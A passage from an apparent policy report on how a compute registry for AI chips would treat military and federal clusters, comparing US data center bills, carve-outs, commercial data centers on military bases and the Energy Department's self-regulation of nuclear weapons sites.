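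The dual-use category would include any commercial data center with even one federal customer. These sites would have to report only as far as the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, prescribed. Under the bill, the director would have to require the same information from them as from private data centers wherever practicable, but also include exemptions that protect national security. A director who used those exemptions freely could remove many of the largest commercial data centers from the register because of a small amount of government work.

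Unlike the European directive, S.5054 would create a second record of the sites it excludes. OMB would have 180 days to set standards for officials to compile information on each dedicated federal data center and send it to the congressional committees that oversee them. The 25-megawatt threshold doesn't apply to this record, so it could include even a small classified site. OMB's director would have to coordinate with the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies but wouldn't need their consent.

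A compute registry could copy this arrangement, counting chips instead of gallons and megawatt-hours. One weakness is that the national security exemptions seem to cover the reports to Congress as well as the public ones. The bill sets no limit on these exemptions, so OMB could apparently excuse the intelligence agencies from both kinds of report.

Senator Dick Durbin's S.4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, uses the same 25-megawatt threshold and does not exclude federal or military sites. It takes its definition of a data center operator from a 2007 energy law, which, according to FindLaw's text, covers "any person or government entity" that builds or operates a data center or buys data center services. El Capitan is above the threshold, so Lawrence Livermore would apparently have to send California an annual report on its data center's energy and water. Affected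 local governments could ask to see the report.

Durbin may not have intended to cover military sites. Drafters often borrow definitions from existing laws, and the 2007 definition comes from a voluntary information program, where including government entities did no harm. California would also find it hard to fine a federal laboratory for failing to report unless Congress clearly allowed it. But the bill shows that a law can cover military sites because nobody wrote an exclusion. The Pentagon would presumably ask for one if the bill began to advance.

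Representative Hillary Scholten introduced H.R. 10005, the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), in July. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, would survey data center operators about their energy and water use every year and publish the results on a dashboard, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill tracker PRIA describes the survey as voluntary, with an interactive map and a list of data centers that gave incomplete answers. PRIA's summary mentions no exclusion for federal sites.

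An agency that owns a secret site could lawfully ignore a voluntary survey, but the list of incomplete answers might reveal that the site exists. The agency would therefore have to stop the survey from being sent. A registry that names holders who don't respond has the same problem, and would need a way to record a refusal without publishing it.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, has already begun collecting data without a new law. For its pilot surveys, EIA identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one data center, so a company with both ordinary and classified sites could choose an ordinary one (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) confirmed in a letter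 to Senator Elizabeth Warren that responses were voluntary. EIA now plans a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026). The pilots went to companies, and it is not yet known whether the mandatory survey will also go to agencies that run their own data centers.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would regulate developers of AI models rather than compute. It would apply to an entity that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $50 million in gross revenue the year before, with stricter duties above $500 million. A federal agency is funded by appropriations rather than revenue, so it would probably fall outside the draft even without an exclusion.

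The draft would still cover companies that sell to the government, but it narrows the risks they must assess. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A developer would have to consider whether criminals could use its model to build a weapon, but not whether the Pentagon could lawfully do so. The developer could also redact its public reports to protect national security if it described and justified the redactions and kept the redacted information for five years. For a classified cloud, redaction is a milder solution than exclusion because the public would at least know that information was missing.

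Another Warner bill, S.5061, would require AI developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most capable models, including the weights, for inspection at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also set up a public registry of frontier models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The inspection and registry requirements both begin when a company introduces a model into commerce, so a model that the NSA trained for its own use would presumably never appear in the registry. King & Spalding considered both Warner bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

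### The government's own inventories

The US government has also kept lists of its own data centers. FITARA, a 2014 law on federal technology purchasing, required 24 large agencies to give the Office of Management and Budget an inventory of theirs. The 24 included the Defense Department but not the CIA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence could waive the requirement for national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. If they did, they had to give Congress their reasons within 30 days. The inventory requirement expired in 2022, and in 2023 Congress passed a successor that focuses on minimum standards for new federal data centers.

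Agencies keep separate inventories of how they use AI. President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 established them, but it exempts AI in defense or national security systems and lets each agency decide which systems those are. OMB guidance from 2024, since replaced, asked the Defense Department for aggregate figures instead of a list of individual uses. That is a modest precedent for the kind of military total that would help a compute registry find missing chips. The inventories themselves would not help much, because they list uses of AI and need not identify the hardware that runs it.

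### The carve-outs compared

In most of these laws and proposals, the agency or company concerned initially decides whether a carve-out applies, and often nobody else reviews that decision. The main exceptions are FITARA, which required an explanation to Congress, and S.5054, which would give much of the decision to OMB.

| Instrument | Threshold | Carve-out | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
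| EU data center database | 500 kilowatts | Sites "used for" defense or civil protection, or serving them "exclusively" | The operator at first, then national authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act | None for AI systems | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The developer or user at first, then national authorities and courts |
| Council of Europe convention | None | National defense is outside its scope; national security is optional | Each country |
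| Commerce Department rule, never finalized | 10²⁰ operations a second | None in words, but "person" probably leaves out federal agencies | The Commerce Department |
| S.5054 (Warner) | 25 megawatts | Sites "owned and operated exclusively by or for the Federal Government" | OMB for dual-use sites; no named official for dedicated ones |
| S.4213 (Durbin) | 25 megawatts | None | Nobody |
| H.R. 10005 (Scholten) | None in the published summary | None in the published summary | Any operator may decline to answer |
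| Great American AI Act draft | 10²⁶ training operations and $50 million in revenue | Risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" | The developer at first, then the courts |
| FITARA inventory, expired | None for the 24 agencies | Waivers for national security systems | The Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
| Federal AI use inventories | None | AI in defense or national security systems | The agency itself |

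## Which clusters would count as military?

A law that treats military clusters differently has to define them, and no simple definition works well for a data center that a company builds on a military base. The definition could depend on who owns the cluster, who operates it, whose land it is on, what it is used for, or whether that use is exclusive. If a campus has 100,000 chips and 20,000 are reserved for a defense agency, the number that count as military ranges from zero to 100,000 depending on the definition. The choice matters in practice because the US armed forces are offering land for large commercial data centers.

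### Commercial data centers on bases

The policy predates the Trump administration. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for public utilities. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the rate at xAI's Colossus, 100 megawatts would power about 67,000 chips. The order also extends to military installations if the projects fit national defense priorities.

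The main offers of base land since then are these:

| Offer | Sites | Prospective tenant | Scale stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Robins (Georgia) | Open to bids | Thousands of acres in all |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss (Texas) | Carlyle | Billions of dollars |
| Army, January 2026 | Dugway Proving Ground (Utah) | CyrusOne | Billions of dollars |
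| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Fort Hood (Texas) | None in the March announcement | None |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine sites, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Pine Bluff Arsenal (Arkansas) and Tooele Army Depot (Utah) | Open to bids | None |

The Air Force offered its land for commercial rather than military uses, though it might buy services from the data centers (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). The tenants would both develop and operate the data centers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

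The Army's January notice, reproduced in SAM Daily (2026), also asked for "commercial data centers". In March the Army chose Carlyle, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data center operator backed by the investment firm KKR. Both would get 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Neither deal was final yet, and the Army was about to start negotiating, as the Association of Defense Communities' *Army Opens Two Contracts for Data Centers* (2026) noted. The companies would finance, build, run and decommission the centers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

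*US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, under the November offer, the Army prefers projects that come with their own power plant and won't consider proposals for a data center alone. A campus that makes its own electricity might hardly appear in a utility's records, so a registrar would lose one of the easiest ways to check a declared number of chips.

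Neither service appears to have published how much of this capacity would be for defense use. The share could be zero at an Air Force site if the service buys nothing from its tenant. It could also be hard to see, because the Army is using section 2667 of Title 10, which lets a tenant pay rent in kind. A developer might be able to pay partly in computing time, and the Army would then use the cluster without a separate cloud services contract.

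Placing a cluster on a base changes which governments can interfere with it. San Diego is considering a ban on data centers, but the city would be nearly powerless to stop one on the Navy's NAVWAR site (Elmer, 2026, *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*). Federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting unless Congress clearly waives the immunity, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. Representative Sara Jacobs says her bill would require local approval for any data center on the San Diego property (Elmer, 2026, *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*). Because the immunity protects against states and cities, it would not prevent Congress from making a tenant on a base report its chips to a federal registry.

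A lot of military AI also runs on commercial chips far from any base. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use showed defense leaders how much they relied on AI to process intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled worrying that the software might go down or refuse a task during a fight. Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Middle East at the start of its war with the United States, so an enemy may treat a company's cluster as a military target regardless of how American law classifies it.

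### What Executive Order 14299 does

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for commercial data centers. Oak Ridge and Savannah River also do nuclear weapons work, so a private data center there could be close to a weapons plant but have no connection to it.

Two months earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It is mostly about reactors, but section 4(a) directs the Energy Secretary to start the process of designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities". The data centers must be "located at or operated in coordination with" Energy Department facilities, so a company's off-site data center could qualify. The order does not designate any data centers itself, and the words "where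 appropriate" leave that choice to the Secretary.

Despite its name, the designation concerns a data center's electricity supply and does not make the data center part of the military. The term comes from a 2015 addition to the Federal Power Act and covers facilities in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC, that are critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. Once the Secretary designates a facility, the lines and plants that serve it become "defense critical electric infrastructure". If the president then declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can order emergency measures to protect or restore that infrastructure.

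The order tries to extend this status to all the power generation that a designated data center needs, but an executive order can't amend the statute, which excludes equipment that the facility's owner or operator owns or operates. A reactor that a cloud company built and ran for itself would therefore seem not to qualify.

Designation doesn't make the government the owner or operator of the data center, classify the work in it, or excuse the company from reporting to anyone. It could make some details of a campus's power supply unavailable to journalists, because the same part of the Federal Power Act lets the government withhold sensitive information about the grid from public records requests. A federal registrar could still ask the company for those details.

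If a registry law borrowed the order's label and excluded all critical defense facilities, the Energy Secretary could remove a whole commercial campus from the registry by designating it to secure its power supply. The order allows designation "in whole or in part", so the Secretary could designate only the hall that does defense work, but the order doesn't require this.

### The Garamendi amendment

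Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, made the most detailed attempt to find out what the base data centers are for. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026), dated June 4, would have changed the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual law that sets defense policy. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to certify certain facts to the House and Senate armed services committees at least 90 days before signing a lease, license, permit or similar agreement for a commercial data center.

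Several of those facts would help to draw the boundary:

- the operational military use of the data center, in detail
- the specific programs or systems that would use its computing capacity
- whether any capacity would be for commercial use, and on what conditions
- whether the contract required the department to use the facility, or would later

The Secretary would also have had to determine that the data center posed no risk to national defense. Other items covered cost, backup power, water, noise, foreign components and the security of nearby classified work. Once a center was running, the department would have reported every year on its military uses, energy, water, outages and security incidents.

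The amendment would have produced much of the information a registrar needs to judge a mixed site, but not the size of the military share. It would have required the names of programs but not the number of chips, so the committees could have learned that an agency used a campus without learning whether it used 200 chips or 20,000. An agency would probably guard program names more closely than a chip count.

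It also applies only to agreements with commercial entities, so it would leave out clusters that the Pentagon builds and runs for itself. It binds only the Secretary of Defense, not the CIA or the nuclear weapons laboratories. The reports would go to Congress, which could not easily compare them with a registry of private chips unless the law required it to.

The Secretary would have to describe a military use for each data center and also certify that the military would not reasonably need the leased land for 50 years. Both can be true, since the military might need the computing but not the land. But an entirely commercial center of the kind the Air Force offered has no military use to describe, and it is unclear from the text whether the Secretary could approve one by stating that it has none.

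Representative Mike Levin said that neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nor the Pentagon had properly briefed lawmakers, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. The lawmakers' main worry was the water and power that the centers would use.

### The Pentagon's objections and the fate of the bills

The Pentagon's reported objections are mostly about where equipment comes from. Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer, asked Congress in June to drop possible restrictions from the House defense spending bill. He argued that limits on technology from China, Russia and Iran would harm the supply chain when production was already expensive. The department also feared that the limits would discourage companies from working with the military. *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026),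 from the Association of Defense Communities, summarized his argument from a report in Crypto Briefing.

An unnamed senior Army official had made a similar case earlier that month. The official told reporters that two proposals to limit Chinese-sourced equipment could make the centers difficult to build, because American industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary components. Bloomberg's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) described this as a warning against more oversight in general, but the specific complaint was about parts. A rule requiring a company to report its chips would not force it to replace any of them, though the Pentagon could still argue that paperwork and disclosure scare off investors.

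Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, won committee approval for an amendment against Chinese components in data centers on military bases (Quesada, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*, 2026). It would bar companies that lease department land from installing equipment with certain foreign-made circuit boards, semiconductors and other parts. The House passed the defense bill with this provision in July, and the Army warned that the restriction put more than $1.3 billion of private investment at risk (Newsmax, *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, 2026). To prove compliance, a tenant would presumably need a more detailed hardware inventory than a compute registry would require.

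Garamendi's amendment probably failed. Its text is dated June 4, the day the House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers before approving the bill 44 to 12, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). The Senate's version requires less. Its section 1625 calls for a report by 2028 on a strategy for data center infrastructure, including private centers on bases, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Congress was still working on the final defense bill in early December 2026.

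The separate House defense spending bill does include language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 27 in June (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's counterpart, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting the committee's amendments in mid-November. Neither spending bill appears to have become law by early December.

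That left in force a weaker rule from the previous year's defense act. The Secretary must ensure that plans for data centers on military installations account for energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This is an instruction to planners, and an outsider couldn't use it to identify which chips do military work.

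### Five tests on one campus

Suppose a cloud company leases land on an air base and builds a campus with 100,000 AI chips. The company owns the chips, and its own staff run them. A contract reserves 20,000 chips in a separate hall for a defense agency, and the company rents the other 80,000 to commercial customers. The Army and Air Force have invited companies to build similar campuses.

If a civilian registry excluded military clusters, the number of chips left out would depend on the test for military status and on whether that test applied to a whole campus or to each data hall separately.

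| Test for "military" | Chips removed, whole campus | Chips removed, hall by hall |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns it | 0 | 0 |
| The government operates it | 0 | 0 |
| It is on military land | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| It has a defense use | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Its only use is defense | 0 | 20,000 |

An ownership test would exempt none of the chips, because the company owns them all. The registry would record the 80,000 commercial chips, but also the 20,000 that the agency may want to hide. The company could escape the registry by selling all 100,000 chips to the agency for a token price and leasing 80,000 back. The government would then own the whole campus, and the commercial customers would notice no difference. A registrar could counter this by asking who paid for the chips and who would bear the loss if they failed.

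If a law classified clusters by who operates them, the whole hypothetical campus would stay under the registry's jurisdiction, because the cloud company's engineers operate it. But a contractor also operates Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so the same test would make its nuclear weapons computer, El Capitan, a civilian machine. The law could avoid that result by treating a contractor as part of the agency that hired it. The cloud company could then ask the agency to hire it to "operate" the entire campus, which would also exempt the 80,000 chips it rents to other customers.

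The land test is easy to apply with a map, but it damages the registry more than the other tests do. It excludes 80,000 chips that have no defense purpose, while a Top Secret cloud region stays in the registry because it is on ordinary commercial land. A company could exploit the test by leasing land on a base, and one that wanted the land anyway would get the exclusion at no extra cost.

The test could also leave some chips out of both sets of records. The defense agency would probably declare the 20,000 chips it uses, and nobody would declare the rest. In the hypothetical country described earlier, where the military declares a total and 100,000 chips remain unexplained, the gap would grow to 180,000. That is almost enough to hide a cluster the size of Colossus, even though the additional 80,000 chips would be in a building that anyone could find.

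Testing for defense use gives a better count, but only if the test applies to each hall separately. Otherwise one small defense contract would exempt the whole campus from the registry, as under the literal reading of the European directive. Even for a single hall, "use" is hard to define. The agency might need its 20,000 chips only during exercises and let the company rent them out for the rest of the year. It might also hold an option to use all 100,000 in a crisis, which would let the owner describe the campus as reserved for defense even when there is no crisis. An agency that sends questions to a shared commercial model uses thousands of chips for a few seconds at a time, alongside many other customers.

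Requiring exclusive use stops most of these tricks. The test exempts nothing if it applies to the whole campus, which also has commercial customers, and only the agency's 20,000 chips if it applies to each hall separately. The European directive uses the word "exclusively" without specifying the unit, and similar disputes have arisen over nuclear sites with both civilian and military uses. The owner could still change the units by moving 60,000 chips into a subsidiary whose only customer is the agency. The agency could then sponsor the parent company's training runs on those chips as "defense research".

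An exclusive-use test could also bring a military hall into the registry for a short time. If the company rented out the agency's hall for one weekend, 20,000 chips would enter the registry on Saturday and leave on Monday, and a rival who could read the registry would notice. The law would need to set a period, such as a quarter, and count a hall as military only if it did no other work during that period.

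Of the five, exclusive use judged hall by hall draws the most sensible line, but like any test of purpose, it is hard to check at a secret site. It would be more practical to count a hall as military if a defense agency had the sole right to use its chips for the whole period, under a contract that a cleared official outside the agency could read. The official would check the contract and the payments behind it, without having to inspect any workloads.

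Cheating would then be expensive for a company acting alone. To remove the 80,000 commercial chips from the registry, it would need the agency to contract for them too. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost the agency about $1.4 billion a year, and an auditor could look for payments from the company back to the agency. But a government that wanted to hide its own project could pay that amount itself.

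## How does the US Energy Department regulate its own nuclear weapons sites?

The US Energy Department makes the country's nuclear warheads and also regulates nuclear safety at the sites that make them. It writes the rules, approves the safety documents, inspects the work, fines its contractors and decides on exemptions. If defense and intelligence agencies kept the official record of their own AI clusters, they would be regulating themselves in much the same way. The weapons sites provide seven decades of evidence on how self-regulation works in practice.

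### How the arrangement arose

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission already owned the plants that made nuclear weapons, and the act did not require it to license them. Over the next two decades, critics objected that a single agency was both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Congress split the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation of civilian reactors, while weapons work went to a research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

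Congress had ended the conflict of interest for civilian nuclear power but kept it for weapons. It later amended the Atomic Energy Act to describe the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of defense nuclear facilities. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an Energy Department presentation, quotes the passage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does license a few department facilities, because the 1974 law gave it authority over a short list that includes certain demonstration reactors and storage sites for high-level waste. One is the spent fuel storage site at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. The NRC's closest involvement with the weapons program was a plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, meant to turn surplus plutonium leaving the program into fuel for commercial reactors. Congress put that plant under the NRC in 1998, and the department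 canceled it in 2018 before it was finished.

### From rule to fine

Two regulations do most of the work. Part 835 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations protects workers from radiation and limits their dose to 5 rem a year. Part 830 requires a contractor to show that a nuclear facility is safe. Its Subpart B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers any facility with enough radioactive material for a serious accident, and the process has four main steps:

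1. The contractor writes a documented safety analysis, which describes the building and the work, identifies natural and human-made hazards, and sets out the controls against them.
2. It turns the most important controls into technical safety requirements, which are operating limits that it can't change without the department's approval.
3. The department reviews these documents and approves them in a safety evaluation report. The Code of Federal Regulations bars the contractor from operating a new facility before then.
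4. Whenever the contractor later wants to change the building or its procedures, it checks whether the change raises an "unreviewed safety question" that needs the department's approval.

The approved analysis and controls are called the facility's safety basis. At weapons sites, the federal staff in a local field office of NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons branch, usually approve it. The Los Alamos field office approved the safety basis for the laboratory's plutonium facility in February 2026 and gave the contractor 60 days to plan how to implement it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026). These reviews can lead to changes in a document, but the field office belongs to the same agency that needs the plutonium facility to produce.

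The Department of Energy's internal orders rank below its regulations, are more detailed, and bind a contractor only through its contract. *Facility Safety* (2026), a department order on matters such as fire protection and earthquakes, includes contractor requirements that the department's contracting officers must insert into each affected contract. This can happen quickly. The department approved the order on August 5, 2026, and the contract list of Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, shows it in force on August 18. If the department cancels an order, the contractor must keep following the old requirements until someone amends the contract.

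Department employees called Facility Representatives watch the daily work on site, and the more hazardous facilities undergo a readiness review before they start up or restart. An internal Office of Enforcement investigates violations, and can investigate an incident even after a contractor reports it closed. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told the contractor at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, that the office would investigate a classified computer left unattended and improperly protected. The contractor had itself found the computer in November 2025 and had reported the incident closed in February.

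The office can fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Congress created these fines in 1988, partly because the government covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, which weakens their financial incentive to be careful. At first the law exempted seven nonprofit contractors, as the Department of Energy noted when revising its rules in 2000. One of them was the University of California, which then ran both Los Alamos and Livermore. In 2005 Congress ended that exemption for later contracts, but it capped a nonprofit's fines at the fees it earns under the contract in a year.

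The power to stop work and the power to waive a rule belong to different people:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Stop a task that puts workers in imminent danger | Any worker on the task |
| Stop some or all of a contractor's work | The department's contracting officer |
| Order a contractor to comply with a nuclear safety rule | The Secretary of Energy |
| Exempt a weapons facility from Part 830 | NNSA's senior safety official |
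| Exempt a facility from the *Facility Safety* order | The official who approves its safety documents |
| Exempt a facility from industry codes that apply under that order | The contractor |

Everyone in the table's right-hand column works for the department or its contractor. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, can only advise the department. The Navy's reactor program is even more self-contained, because its own director decides how far the *Facility Safety* order applies to it.

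### The record that discredited self-regulation

Fernald, a plant near Cincinnati, processed uranium for weapons. In 1984 its neighbors learned that the plant's dust collectors had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium and that three wells outside the fence were contaminated. People inside the program had learned about the wells in 1981. The neighbors sued, and the department settled in 1989 for $78 million.

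In 1986, the department made public about 19,000 pages of old records on Hanford, its plutonium complex in Washington state. They showed that the site's operators had deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a military experiment in December 1949, compared with fewer than 30 in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People living downwind did not learn of the experiment until the records came out 36 years later.

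Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for warheads. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the plant's contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department had its own staff at the plant but had not brought the case.

In the department's current explanation, Sosson says only that "growing concerns" about how well it was protecting workers and the public led Congress to create the safety board. Energy Secretary James Watkins was franker in 1989, blaming a culture in which managers had treated production and safety as incompatible goals. His explanation fits Rocky Flats and Fernald better than Hanford's iodine release, where the main problem was secrecy.

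Most of the violations in these cases took place before the department had binding nuclear safety rules or could fine anyone for breaking them, so the cases are not a fair test of the present system. The department acknowledges that it later adopted Part 830 in response to outside assessments. But the cases show that an agency that regulates itself can know about a problem for years before anyone outside learns of it.

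### The attempt to replace it

In January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee on external regulation. That December the committee recommended that outside regulators oversee nearly all nuclear safety at the department's sites, including weapons sites. In 1996 the department endorsed phasing out self-regulation over ten years and announced that it would immediately seek a law putting its sites under the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), according to *Department of Energy*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

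The plan shrank quickly. By June 1997 a new secretary, Federico Peña, had agreed with the NRC on a pilot program instead. NRC staff would carry out "simulated regulation", judging each facility against the standards they thought appropriate without any power to enforce them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) planned to complete between six and ten tests in two years, but only three took place:

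- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California
- a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee
- a storage basin for spent fuel at Savannah River

Oak Ridge and Savannah River also did weapons work, but the pilots did not include any of it.

As NRC chairman, Dicus (1999) reported the agency's conclusions to Congress in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*. The pilots had revealed no significant obstacle to NRC regulation of similar non-defense facilities, and few of the facilities or procedures tested would need to change. When contractors followed the department's own requirements, facilities were generally about as safe as they would be under NRC regulation. Regulating a whole site looked more efficient than regulating one building, because buildings share services such as emergency response. Dicus favored outside regulation mainly because it would end the department's conflict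 of interest in regulating itself. It would also open the facilities to more public scrutiny and let the department move money from safety oversight to its main work.

The NRC and the Energy Department disagreed about cost. The NRC expected to need about a fifth of one employee's time each year to regulate the Berkeley laboratory, and Dicus called the department's estimates for the transition considerably higher than justified. The NRC's figure is a poor guide to the cost of regulating weapons sites, though, because none of the pilot facilities was a reactor, a weapons plant or a heavily contaminated site. Dicus conceded that the pilots did not allow a precise cost estimate for the whole complex.

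Energy Secretary Bill Richardson abandoned the idea of external regulation in 1999 on the grounds that its costs would probably outweigh its benefits. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) found that this contradicted the pilot results of the department, the NRC and OSHA. It reported that the pilots and the two regulators' earlier experience showed that external regulation improved safety and was unlikely to be prohibitively expensive. It also noted that each of the last three secretaries had changed the department's position. This suggests that the decision depended at least as much on who was in charge as on the evidence.

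The department had a better case for keeping control of weapons work. In a report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) concluded that external regulation of nuclear defense activities would harm national security, raise operating costs and do little or nothing to improve the department's credibility. The board had an interest in the outcome, because a regulator with binding powers might have made it redundant, but it knew the weapons sites far better than the NRC did. The NRC was not eager to take on the work. Its staffing was at a 20-year low, and Dicus warned that the public would be no safer overall if the new work distracted the agency from civilian reactors.

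NRC staff later drew up a plan to license ten department facilities, but Congress never passed the law the plan required. The pilots had made a good case for outside regulation of civilian laboratories, but they hadn't settled whether it would also suit weapons sites. A pilot for a compute registry would have the same flaw if it covered only unclassified clusters, so it should include at least one classified machine like El Capitan. Otherwise, the makers of a secret cluster could dismiss the results.

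### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since then the department has continued to regulate itself, and it has recently begun to loosen its rules. In August 2026 it released the first results of a review formerly called Project Velocity. The department had revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in the Berkeley laboratory's contract, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

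The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says that outdated and duplicative requirements were taking up scientists' time, and that Congress, GAO and the National Academies have complained about the complexity of the directives for more than three decades. This is a reasonable argument for fewer directives, but it doesn't show whether the department has cut the right ones.

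The new *Facility Safety* order also requires the official who approves a facility's safety documents to decide on an exemption request within 14 calendar days of receiving a substantially complete one. In March 2026, under the previous order, the Pantex field office endorsed an exemption request and sent it to NNSA headquarters. Field offices often approve safety documents, so the new order apparently lets many exemption decisions stay at the site. The 14-day limit may make officials more inclined to approve technical requests, particularly when the plant is behind schedule.

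The radiation rules have caused more confusion. Part 835 limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and also requires contractors to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Even if a worker is receiving only 3 rem a year, the contractor has to look for reasonable ways to reduce the dose.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright moved to end ALARA in a memo dated January 9, 2026, arguing that it rested on a flawed view of risk and added unnecessary costs, Facilities Dive reported. The aim was to make it easier for private companies to develop advanced reactors, according to Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*. A week later, a department spokesperson said the standards "have not been removed or modified", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026).

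Both statements may be accurate. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025) quoted an earlier version of the memo, which would remove ALARA from Part 835 only after a formal rulemaking. The department could therefore have decided to drop the principle while the regulation still required it. Nuclear Watch, a campaign group, objected that political appointees with little background in radiation safety were overturning decades of accepted practice. Idaho National Laboratory had recommended keeping the 5-rem limit and dropping the ALARA requirements below it in July 2025, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*.

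A third change would have made many regulations expire automatically. An executive order of April 2025 told several agencies to attach expiry dates, or "sunsets", to their energy regulations. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed adding them to 28 parts of its code. Twenty-one parts would expire after one year, and the other seven, mostly on security and classified information, after five. Officials could extend a part before it expired.

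The department left its core safety rules out of a policy it was applying widely elsewhere. These rules were Parts 830 and 835, along with Part 820, which governs enforcement. The department reasoned that they support the government's liability cover for nuclear accidents, and that contractors might refuse to work without that cover.

The one-year list did include Part 824, the procedure for fining contractors that mishandle classified information, and Part 708, which protects contractor employees who report wrongdoing. Part 824 would presumably govern any fine over the unattended computer at Pantex.

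Commenters objected that, under the Energy Department's sunset rule, a regulation could lapse even if the department never held the public consultation it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

### The Pantex exemptions

NNSA has permanently exempted two projects at Pantex from all of Subpart B, the part of the rules that requires a safety basis. The first is the Material Staging Capability, a planned facility for holding weapons and nuclear material. The second covers every existing building in Zone 4, a high-security area where workers store nuclear explosives and prepare them for transport.

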